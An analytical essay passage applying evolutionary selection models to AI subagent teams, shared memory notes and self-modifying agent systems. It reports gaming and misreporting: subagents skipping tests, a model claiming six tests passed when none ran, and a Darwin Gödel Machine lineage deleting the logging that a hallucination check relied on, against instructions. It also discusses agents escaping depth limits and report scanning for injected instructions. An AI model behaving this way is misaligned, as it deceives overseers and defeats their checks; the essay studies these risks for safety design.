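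Claude Code has some protection on this return path. According to Anthropic, it scans each subagent's final report and flags text that imitates system messages or mentions certain permission settings. The orchestrator also receives the report under a header that labels any instructions inside it as having no authority from the user. But the scan changes the report only by adding a backslash or a warning line, and it does not judge whether the content is harmful, so a plain remark about slow tests would pass unmarked.

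Agents that can write to one another add more arrows to the graph. Claude Code's agent teams, for example, consist of a lead session and teammates that, according to Anthropic, communicate directly with each other. If every teammate were equally likely to take up a habit from any other, habits would spread roughly as in Moran's process, without passing through the lead.

### How the spawning rules compare

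In another possible design, the orchestrator starts all new subagents but copies the best performer. Suppose it rates ten reports and gives the brief behind the highest-rated one to all ten subagents in the next round. The winning brief then reaches fixation in a single round. If a test-skipper is 1.5 times as likely as each of the others to come top, its chance of fixation is 1.5 ÷ 10.5, or 0.14. This is well below the 0.34 in the pool of ten, because a small advantage can't build up in a single draw. But if skipping tests produces such clean reports that the test-skipper always comes top, its chance is 1.

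Selection can't occur when the number of workers is fixed in advance. For example, OpenAI describes an experimental Codex tool that reads a table and starts one worker per row, giving each the same instruction filled in with that row's contents. Each worker has to report exactly once, and none affects how many other workers are started.

When subagents can create their own subagents (recursive spawning), new agents join the team instead of replacing members, so the orchestrator is still the only root of the family tree. A drifted subagent cannot take over branches that do not descend from it, but its descendants' share of each new layer can still grow if it leaves more offspring than the others.

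The table shows the chance that a variant starting in one subagent takes over a team of ten, if its relative fitness is 1.5 and copying is perfect.

| Spawning rule | Chance of taking over | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Only the orchestrator spawns | 0 | Whether the orchestrator itself drifts |
| The orchestrator copies the best performer | 0.14, or up to 1 if the habit reliably raises ratings | What the ratings measure |
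| Subagents spawn down to a depth limit | 0, but its share of each new layer can rise | Number of layers |
| Standing pool, copies replace random members | 0.34 | Size of the advantage |
| Standing pool, copies spread through a central member | 0.52 | Where the variant begins |
| Everyone leaves the same number of offspring | 0 | Nothing, since shares stay constant |

Designs also differ in how easily a user can remove a lineage. In OpenClaw, cancelling an orchestrator also cancels every agent below it, so a user who finds the agent where a bad habit began can stop it and its running descendants together. In a standing pool, the user can't do this in one step unless someone has recorded which agent came from which.

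### How many generations a variant needs

With recursive spawning, what counts is how far a variant can get before it reaches the depth limit. Each generation multiplies the ratio of drifted agents to other agents by r. At a share of 1 per cent the ratio is 1 to 99, and at 50 per cent it is 1 to 1, so the ratio has to grow 99-fold. The number of generations needed is

log 99 ÷ log r

For r = 1.5, this is about 11. Claude Code's default of three layers allows two generations, from the first layer to the second and from the second to the third. OpenClaw's default of five layers allows four.

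| Relative fitness | Generations from 1% to 50% | Share after 2 generations | Share after 4 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 48 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1.5 | 11 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 3.9% | 14% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 8.3% | 45% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 20% | 86% |

A depth limit thus works well against variants with a moderate advantage but poorly against very prolific ones. In OpenClaw, a variant can have a relative fitness of 5 if it always starts the five children it is allowed while other agents start one each. It can then grow from a small minority to a large majority in four generations.

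A single variant also makes up a larger share of a small team. If one of ten subagents in the first layer skips tests and has a relative fitness of 1.5, the share of test-skippers will double to 20 per cent by the third layer. In a run of that size, this will leave a good many repairs unchecked.

Removing the depth limit would not by itself let a variant with r = 1.5 take over, because the cost of running so many agents would probably stop it first. Suppose one agent in a first layer of 100 skips tests, and test-skippers leave three offspring each while careful agents leave two. After 11 generations, the newest layer alone would have about 380,000 agents. Imperfect copying would also slow the variant's spread. At a fidelity of 0.8, it would need 20 generations to grow from 1 to 20 per cent of a layer.

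A variant's chances also depend on how the software allocates places. Claude Code has one cap for the whole session, so a branch that fills the free places keeps other branches from growing. OpenClaw gives each nested orchestrator its own allowance for running children, so a prolific branch raises its share without taking places from careful agents, although they may all still draw on the same budget.

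### How tissues restrain their own cells

Bodies face a similar problem on a much larger scale. The small intestine alone sheds about ten billion cells a day and has to replace them, and each division can produce a mutant that divides faster than its neighbours. Selection among cells would favour such mutants, even though they harm the body and can lead to cancer.

Many tissues renew themselves through a hierarchy of cells. A few stem cells at the base can replace themselves as well as produce other cells. Their offspring divide a limited number of times, become more specialised at each stage, and are shed after they stop dividing. Martin Nowak, Franziska Michor, Yoh Iwasa and colleagues showed in 2003 that this arrangement slows evolution among cells, because mutations outside the stem cells tend to be lost when the tissue sheds the cells carrying them (recounted in Derényi and Szöllősi,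 2017, *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism*).

Crypts, the small pits in the wall of the colon, are close to the one-way line. Stem cells sit at the bottom, and their descendants move up until the crypt sheds them at the top. In the model in *Patterns of Proliferative Activity in the Colonic Crypt Determine Crypt Stability*, if no cells die along the way, only a mutation in the stem cell can take over a column of cells.

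Pepper, Sprouffske and Maley (2007), in *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution*, tested the idea in a computer simulation. They introduced single mutants that divided faster or died less often, and counted a mutant as fixed once it made up more than 90 per cent of the cells. In a tissue whose cells simply copied themselves, even moderately faster dividers often reached fixation. In the hierarchy, only some of the mutants that began in stem cells reached fixation. Mutants that began elsewhere failed whatever their advantage, because all their descendants moved on to the next stage and eventually left the tissue.

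Subagents under a depth limit resemble these short-lived dividing cells because they can multiply for a few steps, but each step brings their lineage closer to its end. In the simulation, each additional stage roughly halved the risk, at any given time, that the cells' average division rate would double. But the simulation modeled tissues that renew themselves indefinitely. Within a single orchestrator run, adding layers gives a drifted subagent more generations in which to multiply, so the finding doesn't support raising the depth limit.

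One exception was a tissue with stem cells and just one further stage, which evolved faster than a tissue with a single self-copying stage. Its stem cells had to divide often enough to supply both stages, and each division was another chance for a mutation. An orchestrator that briefs every subagent and reads every report may be in a comparable position, since all that text passes through its context. A middle layer would reduce the load on the orchestrator, but each instruction would have to pass intact through one more handover.

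Derényi and Szöllősi calculated how few divisions cell lineages can go through. Producing N cells from a single one takes at least log₂(N) divisions along the longest lineage, which is about 10 for a thousand cells. They found that a tissue can renew itself throughout life with no more than log₂(N) + 2 divisions, or about 12, if it has enough levels and the cells nearest the root divide slowest. They deliberately left out selection between cells, so their result concerns how many mutations arise and not which ones spread. An orchestrator can start a thousand subagents with one handover each, but if every agent may start only ten, an instruction must pass through three handovers to reach a thousand. If each handover has a fidelity of 0.95, the instruction reaches 86 per cent of the last layer after three handovers, compared with 95 per cent after one.

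Some tissues have several stem cells that can replace one another, so selection can occur within the root. *(A)Symmetric Stem Cell Replication and Cancer* applies the Moran process to the roughly one to ten stem cells of a crypt. A company might run three orchestrators that can replace one another and 97 subagents that cannot spawn. A variant with r = 1.5 that starts in one of the three orchestrators has a 0.47 chance of taking over the root and then everything below it. If it starts in a randomly chosen agent, its chance is only 0.014, compared with 0.33 if all hundred agents could replace one another.

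In the simulation, the dangerous mutation stopped cells from moving on to the next stage. Such a cell's offspring stayed where they were and kept dividing, so the mutant had in effect become a new stem cell. Because the mutants supplied no finished cells, the tissue ran short of them, and its controls responded by stimulating every dividing cell, including the mutants, to divide more. Unless chance eliminated the mutants early, their numbers grew exponentially.

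For subagents, the equivalent is a change that lifts the depth limit. An agent that delegates readily is harmless in the last layer, where it has no spawning tool. An agent that could raise the limit, or start a fresh session with its own layers, would escape the restriction. The feedback may also have a counterpart. If drifted subagents keep delegating and deliver no finished work, an orchestrator that responds to missing results by ordering more subagents will add to the branch that causes the shortage.

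Tissue hierarchies are not perfectly one-way. *Origins of cancer* (Cho, Brown and Mills, 2024) reviews evidence that fully specialised cells can start dividing again and give rise to tumours. Some tissues also don't suppress selection, and Pepper and colleagues point out that the immune system depends on it. A designer who wants agents to compete, for example to find better approaches to a proof, might likewise prefer a standing pool of agents to a single root.

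### Starting places, vacancies and growing teams

The figures for the star depend on where variants arise. *Amplifiers of selection* (Adlam, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2015) reports that a large star amplifies selection if variants are equally likely to arise in any position, but suppresses it if they arise during reproduction. Variants that arise during reproduction appear where offspring most often land, which in a star is the centre, and a competitor soon replaces them there. For ten agents and r = 1.5, nine out of ten such variants would begin in the centre, and their average chance of fixation would be 0.12, compared with 0.47 when every position is equally likely.

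Variants can arise among agents through drift or copying errors. A subagent that gives up on tests after waiting an hour has drifted during its work, which could happen to an agent in any position. A rule lost when one agent writes a brief for another is a copying error. In a system with a single root, a copying error can't begin in the orchestrator because nothing replaces it. Copying errors disappear with the subagents that received them, so only drift in the orchestrator's own work can reach the whole team.

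A variant's chances also depend on the order of events. The models so far first choose an agent to copy and then a place for the copy. If a place falls vacant first and the neighbours then compete to fill it, the star suppresses selection, as *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation* (2019) explains. With ten agents and r = 1.5, a variant on the star then has an average chance of 0.14 of taking over, compared with 0.31 in a pool where anyone can fill a vacancy. *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics* reports that most random networks also amplify selection when copying comes first and suppress it when the vacancy comes first. In a busy Claude Code session the vacancy comes first, because at the cap it can't start a new subagent until another has finished.

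All these graphs also assume a constant population size, but most runs start with one agent, grow and then end. Growth makes it easier for a lineage to survive. In the earlier fixed-size team of 20, a single test-skipper's lineage died out about two times in three. In a team that can grow freely, where each test-skipper leaves three helpers and each helper inherits the habit with probability 0.8, the lineage dies out less than once in a hundred runs, because it doesn't have to displace other agents.

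But a variant has little time to take over in a short run. In a pool of ten, a variant that starts with one copy needs at least nine replacements to reach fixation, and usually many more, since it also loses places along the way. Most subagents finish one job and stop, so many runs will end with both the drifted and the careful lineages still present.

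## Can a terminated subagent still influence later ones?

A terminated subagent can't spawn anything, and its lineage ends with the run, but its report may remain afterward. If an orchestrator saves something from the report and a later agent reads it, a habit can pass between agents that never ran at the same time. Depth limits don't prevent this, because they restrict which agents can start others, not which files agents read.

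### From a report to a later brief

A terminated subagent can still influence later ones through its report, which enters the orchestrator's context. During the same run, the orchestrator may draw on the report when it writes the next subagent's brief. To reach a later run, some of the report has to be saved in a file, such as notes, a revised template, or a skill library, which is a collection of saved procedures that agents can reuse.

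Claude Code writes notes of this kind itself, using a feature Anthropic calls auto memory. Each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes, and subagents can keep notes of their own. i-SCOOP's *claude managed agents memory* describes a similar feature for agents that run on Anthropic's servers. These agents read and edit a memory folder with their ordinary file tools, and they can use it to share what they have learned with other agents.

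A saved file makes a difference in the case of the two subagents that skipped the tests. Suppose both write in their reports that the test suite is slow and that they checked their repairs by reading the code.

If the user restores the template after every run and keeps nothing else, the next ten subagents start as the first ten did. The tests are still slow, so about two of the ten will probably skip them again, and the share will still be about 20 per cent after ten runs. The habit recurs because each run starts with the same template and the same slow tests, not because any agent inherited it from an earlier run.

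Now suppose the orchestrator saves the note "The test suite is slow, so check changes by reading them." In the second run, all ten subagents load it. Two would have skipped the tests anyway, and if half of the other eight follow the note, six skip them. The orchestrator receives six quick reports with no failing tests and adds a second note, that reading the code has been a reliable check so far. In the third run, eight of the ten skip the tests. Someone then notices the first note and deletes it, but the second remains. Restoring the template would not remove it, because the notes are in a different file.

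As agents, the two original test-skippers have a fitness of zero in both versions. What has descendants in the second version is the note.

### What fitness means for a note

A note reproduces only when an agent's loading it leads to a new text with the same advice. A note that a thousand agents read and none rewrites has no offspring, like the template that starts thousands of subagents but that nobody duplicates. A note's fitness is the number of times agents load it multiplied by the probability that a given load leads to a new text. If ten subagents load a note in each of five runs, and one load in 25 leads to a new text, the note leaves two descendants on average. Another note, loaded just as often but rewritten only once in 100 loads, leaves an average of half a descendant. If the first note's descendants are also rewritten more often than the second's, the notes satisfy Lewontin's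 conditions.

Limited space also makes notes compete. If a file held 300 one-line notes, Claude Code would load the first 200 at the start of a session, and an agent would see the other 100 only if it opened the file. A note's position could therefore affect its fitness more than its accuracy does.

The content of the test-skipping note also gives it an advantage. Agents that follow it find no failing tests, so the records of their work contain none, and an agent that later looks for lessons in those records may well conclude that reading is enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this cycle "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. A faulty rule influences an agent's work, the system stores a record of that work, and a model derives a new rule with the same fault from the record. The model can do this without having the old rule in its input, and deleting the old rule changes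 neither the record nor the rules already derived from it.

Wang and colleagues looked for such inheritance in agents that saved rules over ten rounds of practice. They flagged a rule if agents that loaded it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than agents that didn't. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged parent were flagged more often than rules without one, by as much as 55 percentage points. This difference is h = q − u in the earlier formula, so 0.55 would mean substantial heredity. But the team warns that the figures show only an association. If agents load certain rules mainly for hard tasks, both parent and offspring will look bad, just as a plant and its seedlings will all be short if they grow in the same poor soil.

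Some systems select among notes by an explicit rule. Wang and colleagues tested a version of one called AutoRefine, which deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of well-used skills every two rounds. A skill's score is

(successes ÷ loads) × log(1 + loads)

A skill that agents loaded 100 times with 50 successes scores 2.3, while one they loaded five times with five successes scores 1.8. The rule favours skills that agents already use often, which is partly justified because five trials are little evidence. AutoRefine did better than a store without this upkeep in one of six settings, equally well in one and worse in four, but the two also differed in how they wrote and retrieved skills.

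### Continual Harness

In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an agent revises its own harness while it works. A harness is everything around a model that turns it into an agent, and the editable parts of this one are the prompt, the subagents, the skills and the memory. The team had Google's Gemini models play the video games Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald. Each agent started with only the screen, a text map of the nearby squares, the console's buttons and a generic prompt.

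At regular intervals, a component called the Refiner reads the latest stretch of play. It is the same model with a different job, and it looks for signs of failure such as walking in circles, failed tool calls and stalled goals. It then goes through the four parts in turn:

1. It rewrites the prompt in view of the failures.
2. It creates subagents for jobs that keep recurring, and edits or deletes those that have not been useful.
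3. It turns successful sequences of moves into skills and repairs skills whose code has crashed.
4. It fills gaps in the memory and updates old entries.

The edits take effect at the agent's next step, and the game carries on from where it was.

The benefit of an editable harness depended on the model. With Gemini Pro, the strongest, agents that had the harness reached all 31 milestones in Emerald at a median cost of $130, compared with 98 per cent for $215 without it. With the mid-sized Flash, results varied widely from run to run. With Flash-Lite, the weakest, agents reached 20 per cent of the milestones without the harness and between 3 and 13 per cent with it.

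The Refiner decides which revisions survive. No step tests the new version of a text against the old one on the same task, so a bad revision stays until the Refiner notices a failure and traces it to the right text. Agents never called most of the skills they wrote. A small set received most of the calls, and the Refiner concentrated its repairs on those skills.

A saved instruction can prolong an error, as happened in an earlier project in which people and the agent both edited the harness. The agent was trying to fly to a power plant and wrote a tool for finding it in a menu, but the power plant was not on that menu. It then saved a note that it must use the tool and "trust its output". Because of a formatting mistake in the agent's requests, the tool never ran, and the software just pressed the down button. The agent made the same faulty request 842 times in a loop of 1,003 turns, which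 lasted about three and a half hours, and acted throughout as if the tool were working. The loop ended only when the menu had returned to its starting point.

Texts from one run can also be used in the next. Karten and colleagues started new games with the skills, subagents and memory of an earlier successful run. In Emerald, almost all the skills and subagents that the agents used came from the earlier run. In Red, when the Refiner continued to make changes, the agents called subagents only a handful of times, and 6 per cent of those calls went to inherited ones. The agents called newly written subagents more often, even though these succeeded less often. The paper contradicts itself about how these runs performed. According to the main text, they reached every milestone more efficiently than runs that started from scratch, but according to an appendix, they fell behind even the agents without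 a harness. If the appendix is right, the subagents that spread were the ones that worked less well.

Only some of these texts can undergo selection. Each version of the prompt replaces the last, so no version can leave more successors than another. Skills and subagents exist side by side, and the agent can use, copy or neglect each one separately.

In a follow-up post also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten reports results on 25 puzzle games with hidden rules. Saved skills produced 62 per cent of the agent's actions. The team had also given each memory entry a confidence score, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for one the agent had repeatedly confirmed, to stop weakly supported claims from dominating later decisions. Karten still considers the system vulnerable to misleading evidence and wants the Refiner to audit it better.

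### Rana and Singh's five properties

Continual Harness is also the main example in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a July letter to the journal PNAS. Rana and Singh propose that regulators ask of an AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" and list five properties to check. The table applies them to an ordinary orchestrator, with and without saved notes, and to Continual Harness.

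| Property | Orchestrator, nothing saved | Orchestrator, notes saved | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates instances by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes, from definitions it writes |
| Passes on lasting texts or settings | Only within a run | Yes, between runs | Yes, within and between runs |
| Has ways to produce variation | New briefs | New briefs and notes | Edits to all four parts |
| Faces selection pressures | The orchestrator's view of reports | Also which notes it saves and loads | The Refiner's view of failures |
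| Can act on its environment | Files and commands | Files and commands | Game buttons and sandboxed code |

Saving notes changes the second row most, because without saved notes the system has no heredity from one run to the next, however many agents it creates.

The list works better as a first screening than as a test for natural selection. A system can have all five properties while every note leaves the same number of descendants, in which case the slope b is zero. The fifth property affects how much harm a successful variant could do, but selection doesn't require it. The list also doesn't separate agents from texts, although in the second column the agents multiply and the notes carry the inheritance. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact systems keep lineage records for prompts, memories and tool libraries, which would help because an auditor could use them to count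 descendants.

### How long errors last in memory

Several experiments from 2026 measured what happens to errors after they enter an agent's memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of an agent that answered questions about long conversations, and 80 per cent of them were still there at the end of the conversation. The errors raised the agent's failure rate by 68 percentage points when it had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images supported the right answer. The experiment covered just 20 scenes and one model.

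Persistence also depends on what the error is about. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), errors about a user's preferences lasted longest in one small model, and errors about plans lasted longest in another. Errors about routines, the category closest to test-skipping, lasted partly because they stayed in memory and partly because they changed the questions that came next.

In these studies, the experimenters planted the errors, but agents also make their own. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), some agents that had spent 30 hours learning and taking notes performed worse than agents with no experience. One had written in its notes that it should build towers by throwing the pieces instead of placing them. When the experimenters erased every mention of this from a copy of the notes, an agent using the edited copy built significantly taller towers. Geneticists use the same method when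 they disable a gene to find out what it does. Najarro and colleagues point out that the method suits agents particularly well, because people can read and edit an agent's texts and then replay the run.

The most detailed measurements of memory shared by several agents come from *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Six agents worked for six rounds with a common store of claims, some of them false. Another copy of the model then answered questions using only the store. When the store held one false claim and no true one on a subject, the model repeated the falsehood 97 to 99 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so about as often as three much smaller models. When the store held one true claim and one false one, the model gave only the false answer in 15 per cent of cases. With three or more false claims and a single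 true one, it did so in 42 per cent.

The same experiments provide some evidence against the idea that errors multiply in shared memory. When Li and colleagues stopped the Claude agents from reading the store, the agents made 2.2 claims per scenario instead of 8.3, so most of their earlier claims had resulted from reading one another's. But the number of false claims that entered the store only fell from 28 to 27. The false claims had come from the agents' original sources, and reading the store had mostly added agreement. However, six rounds may be too few for longer chains to form. The store in this comparison also accepted every claim, so extra agreement couldn't help a false one get in.

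### When descent becomes tangled

Shared notes let a habit pass between agents that are not parent and offspring, which biologists call horizontal transmission. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that mixing lines of descent in this way weakens natural selection. A biologist could reply that bacteria evolve very effectively even though they exchange genes, including genes for antibiotic resistance.

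For agents, the objection follows from the earlier formula. Suppose a test-skipper's offspring skip tests with probability q = 0.9, and a careful agent's offspring do so with probability u = 0.1. The heredity term h = q − u is then 0.8. If all the offspring also read a shared note that raises u to 0.7 and leaves q at 0.9, h falls to 0.2, and the effect of selection falls by three quarters. Test-skipping becomes more common, but it depends much less on whether an agent's parent skipped tests.

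For the habit itself, horizontal transmission can be an advantage. Without it, a rare habit spreads only if q × D ÷ C is greater than 1, where D and C are the numbers of offspring that test-skippers and careful agents leave. If each test-skipper also passes the habit to t offspring of other agents, the condition becomes

(q × D + t) ÷ C > 1

Suppose users often shut test-skippers down early, so each leaves one offspring while each careful agent leaves two. With q = 0.8 and no shared notes, the result is 0.4, and the habit soon dies out. If each test-skipper's notes also lead, on average, 1.5 offspring of careful agents to skip tests, the result is 1.15, and the habit spreads even though it halves the number of offspring an agent leaves.

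Plasmids, small rings of DNA that one bacterium can pass to another on contact, are a close parallel. Selection among cells works against a plasmid that slows its host's growth, but the plasmid can still persist if it reaches new hosts often enough. Selection among plasmids favours those that transfer well.

So Boudry and Friederich's point holds for agents that share a memory, but much less for the notes in it, because the notes' descent may be traceable even when the agents' is not. Subagents that load one common file also differ from bacteria in how they inherit. A bacterium gets most of its genes from its parent cell and a few from other bacteria, while these subagents all receive the same notes in every run, so they have few inherited differences for selection to act on.

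Merging notes also weakens selection among them. An agent that tidies a file might combine "run the tests after every change" and "check changes by reading them" into "run the tests when practical". If every new note were an even blend of two old ones chosen at random, the variance V would halve each generation, falling from 0.16 to 0.01 in four generations. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this problem against Darwin in 1867, when many people believed heredity worked by blending. Genes turned out to be inherited whole, and sentences can be too if agents copy them instead of summarising them.

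### Memory designs compared

Saving nothing is the surest way to stop a terminated subagent from influencing later ones, but agents without memory repeat avoidable mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared several designs across three models and three simulated environments: a household, an online shop and a school science laboratory. The table gives the average share of new tasks that the agents completed.

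| What the agent keeps between tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Rules and summaries it has derived | 49.0% |
| Records of past tasks, and derived rules | 49.3% |
| Records of past tasks only | 53.5% |
| Records only, with fresh advice for each task that it then discards | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory was better than none on average, but storing conclusions was worse than storing the records behind them. In a more direct comparison, Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7 per cent of the household tasks when it discarded its advice after each task and 26.7 per cent when it saved the advice for reuse. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gap was only 3.3 percentage points. Discarding advice stops it from being passed on directly, but the records still contain what the agent did under its influence, so later agents can still reproduce its errors.

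A false belief stored in a private memory, such as the notes that one type of subagent keeps in Claude Code, reaches only the agents that read that memory. In *Is this machine playing?*, different agents recorded different false beliefs, and some recorded none. Separate memories therefore preserve variation, and a user who copies the best agent's notes to the others is selecting among those memories. The paper proposes sharing discoveries so that agents can correct one another. Li and colleagues' results support this when a true claim is available to compete with the false one. Otherwise, sharing exposes more agents to the error. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, cites a study in which a biased evaluator's judgements, stored in shared records, affected later agents. The study found no safe level of contamination.

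A review step can keep errors out before later subagents read them. In *Harness Continual Learning* (2026), a proposed revision stays separate from the working system until an evaluator has checked that it is valid, improves current performance and preserves what worked before. This would stop the test-skipping note if the evaluator ran the tests itself, but not if it measured performance by counting reports that came quickly and listed no failures.

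Li and colleagues tested eight rules for admitting claims to a shared store, and every rule that still let useful information through had a weakness. Rules that required two independent sources blocked exact copies of a false claim but usually admitted reworded ones. The best rule admitted only recent, uncontradicted claims from sources marked as authoritative. Under this rule, the model gave false answers 6 to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 47 per cent under the other rules that still let it answer. But when a reworded false claim carried an official label, the figure was 70 per cent. A developer who marks subagents' reports as authoritative would have the same problem.

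Even screened skills can lower an agent's success when they are added to the wrong design. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen each new skill before an agent could save it, success in the online shop rose from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But when they permanently added the screened skills to the design that discards its advice, success fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent.

Versioning makes it easier to undo a mistake that has passed review. *Prime Agent* (2026) records what prompted each edit and what it was meant to achieve, and lets a user return to an earlier version. It also limits entries to one session unless someone explicitly asks to keep them longer.

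Undoing an edit removes only the text it added. If the test-skipping note dates from the first run and three other notes descend from it by the sixth, deleting the original leaves those three in place. Restoring the whole memory to its state before the first run removes all four notes, along with everything useful agents have saved since. A record of which note came from which would let a user delete just those four. The record would have to cover every copy in every agent's memory, which *Always-On Agents* describes as an open problem. The user would also have to recheck the repairs from all six runs, because the program still contains any faults the skipped tests would have caught.

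## What have experiments with reproducing AI agents found?

Some research systems already keep the record of descent that an auditor would want for an agent's notes. Their designers built them to meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, with agents that multiply, vary and pass on their differences, so they are a standard for judging ordinary orchestration. Experimenters can also remove one part of a system and measure the loss. Philosophers dispute whether choosing parents by a score is natural selection or breeding, but variance, fitness and heredity are calculated the same way in both cases.

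### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a programming agent rewrite its own code and kept the modified agents as possible parents of further agents. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the team tested each change on programming tasks.

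The agents inherit code, which covers their tools, their prompts and the steps they follow. The weights of the underlying model never change. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive, the store of all working agents so far.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
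3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The software tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the software discards it.

The rule for picking parents gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

The score is the share of tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. An agent with no working children has a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and 0.047 if it solves a fifth, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen.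 Fitness therefore rises steeply with the score, but the rule holds back lineages that have already multiplied. An agent with a perfect score can't become a parent at all.

The main experiment produced one new agent in each of 80 rounds, and about half of these agents could still edit code. The run spanned far fewer than 80 generations because many of the agents were siblings or cousins. On SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python programs, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The inherited improvements included a tool that replaces a single passage instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best.

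Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with a part removed or changed. The table gives the best agent's score in each version. The Polyglot figures come from a sample of 50 tasks, where scores were higher than on the full set.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, for comparison | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
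| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row is the most informative about selection. If the newest working agent is always the parent, each agent stops reproducing after one working child. Agents still vary and inherit traits, but only the ability to edit code affects how many offspring they leave. The slope b is then zero, and the system gained three points on one benchmark and nothing on the other. The comparison is imperfect because this version also produced a smaller share of working agents, 32.5 per cent against 51.3 per cent.

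In the version where the starting agent makes every edit, selection still operates, but a child can't benefit from its parent's improved skill at editing. This version scored about ten points lower than the full system on each benchmark. Always choosing the best agent as the parent lowered scores by about as much, probably because it neglects lineages that improve late. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their parents. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps on that benchmark are much larger than the full system's usual variation.

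There are reasons to discount the gains somewhat. The better agents generally cost more to run, and making several attempts at each task raises the score partly by spending more. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on building agents, cites a comparison in which automatic evolution of agent code did not consistently beat giving the model more computation per task on the same budget. The improvements also transferred unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent of a SWE-bench sample, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the evolved agent scored only about one point higher than the starting agent with either of two other models.

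### The lineage that removed the evidence

A separate run of 150 rounds was meant to fix a fault similar to test-skipping. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text. In one such case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the team's software put special markers around every real tool call. Markers in the model's own prose showed that it was imitating a call. Each agent got a score of up to 2, with higher scores for fewer imitations and more real tool use. One lineage reached 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another reached 2.0 after two edits. The second edit removed the logging of the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check found no imitations even if the model was still inventing results.

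The team had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding it wasn't enough to prevent the cheating, though, because the agents could edit the code that contained the markers.

In Lo and Zhao's theoretical model, selection on real outcomes can slowly correct a population that has adapted to the wrong target. The Darwin Gödel Machine lacks that correction because it selects parents based on their measured scores, not on whether any test ran. An agent that cheated its way to 1.9 would have been a favoured parent, though the agent with 2.0 could have had no more children if the usual rule about perfect scores applied in this run.

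The agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, because the team kept both outside the code the agents could edit. According to *Dalek*, a later system called Hyperagents puts the procedure for modifying agents inside the editable program too.

### High scorers with disappointing descendants

The rule for choosing parents relies on heredity. It gives high scorers more children on the assumption that their descendants will also score highly. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by taking finished family trees and comparing the score used to choose parents with the best score among each agent's descendants.

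An agent's own score correlated only weakly with its descendants' best scores. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, with more weight given to agents that had taken more tests. For SICA, a similar system, it was 0.44 on the SWE-bench sample and 0.27 on Polyglot. If the relation is roughly linear, a correlation of 0.29 means that an agent's own score accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

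This matters for Lewontin's third condition, that fitness be heritable. In such a system, an agent's expected number of children depends mainly on its score. If a high scorer's children score no better than other agents, they will on average have no more children than others do, and its lineage's share of the population stops growing after one generation. If the software picks parents that score 10 points above the mean and the slope h is 0.3, their children will average only 3 points above it, before counting the effect of any new edits.

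The measured correlations don't estimate h, however, because they concern the best of all later descendants rather than the average child, and a large family has more chances to include one high scorer. Noise in the test scores also makes any correlation between them look weaker than it is. The safest conclusion is that fitness in these systems is heritable, but much less so than is assumed when parents are chosen.

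The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the pooled test results of the agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. Dairy farmers similarly judge bulls, which give no milk, by their daughters' yields. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A solves 20 and its two children solve 36 each, while agent B solves 30 and its two children solve 24 each. B's own score is higher, and the Darwin Gödel Machine would be about three times as likely to choose it. But A's family solved 51 per cent of its tasks and B's family 43 per cent, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours A.

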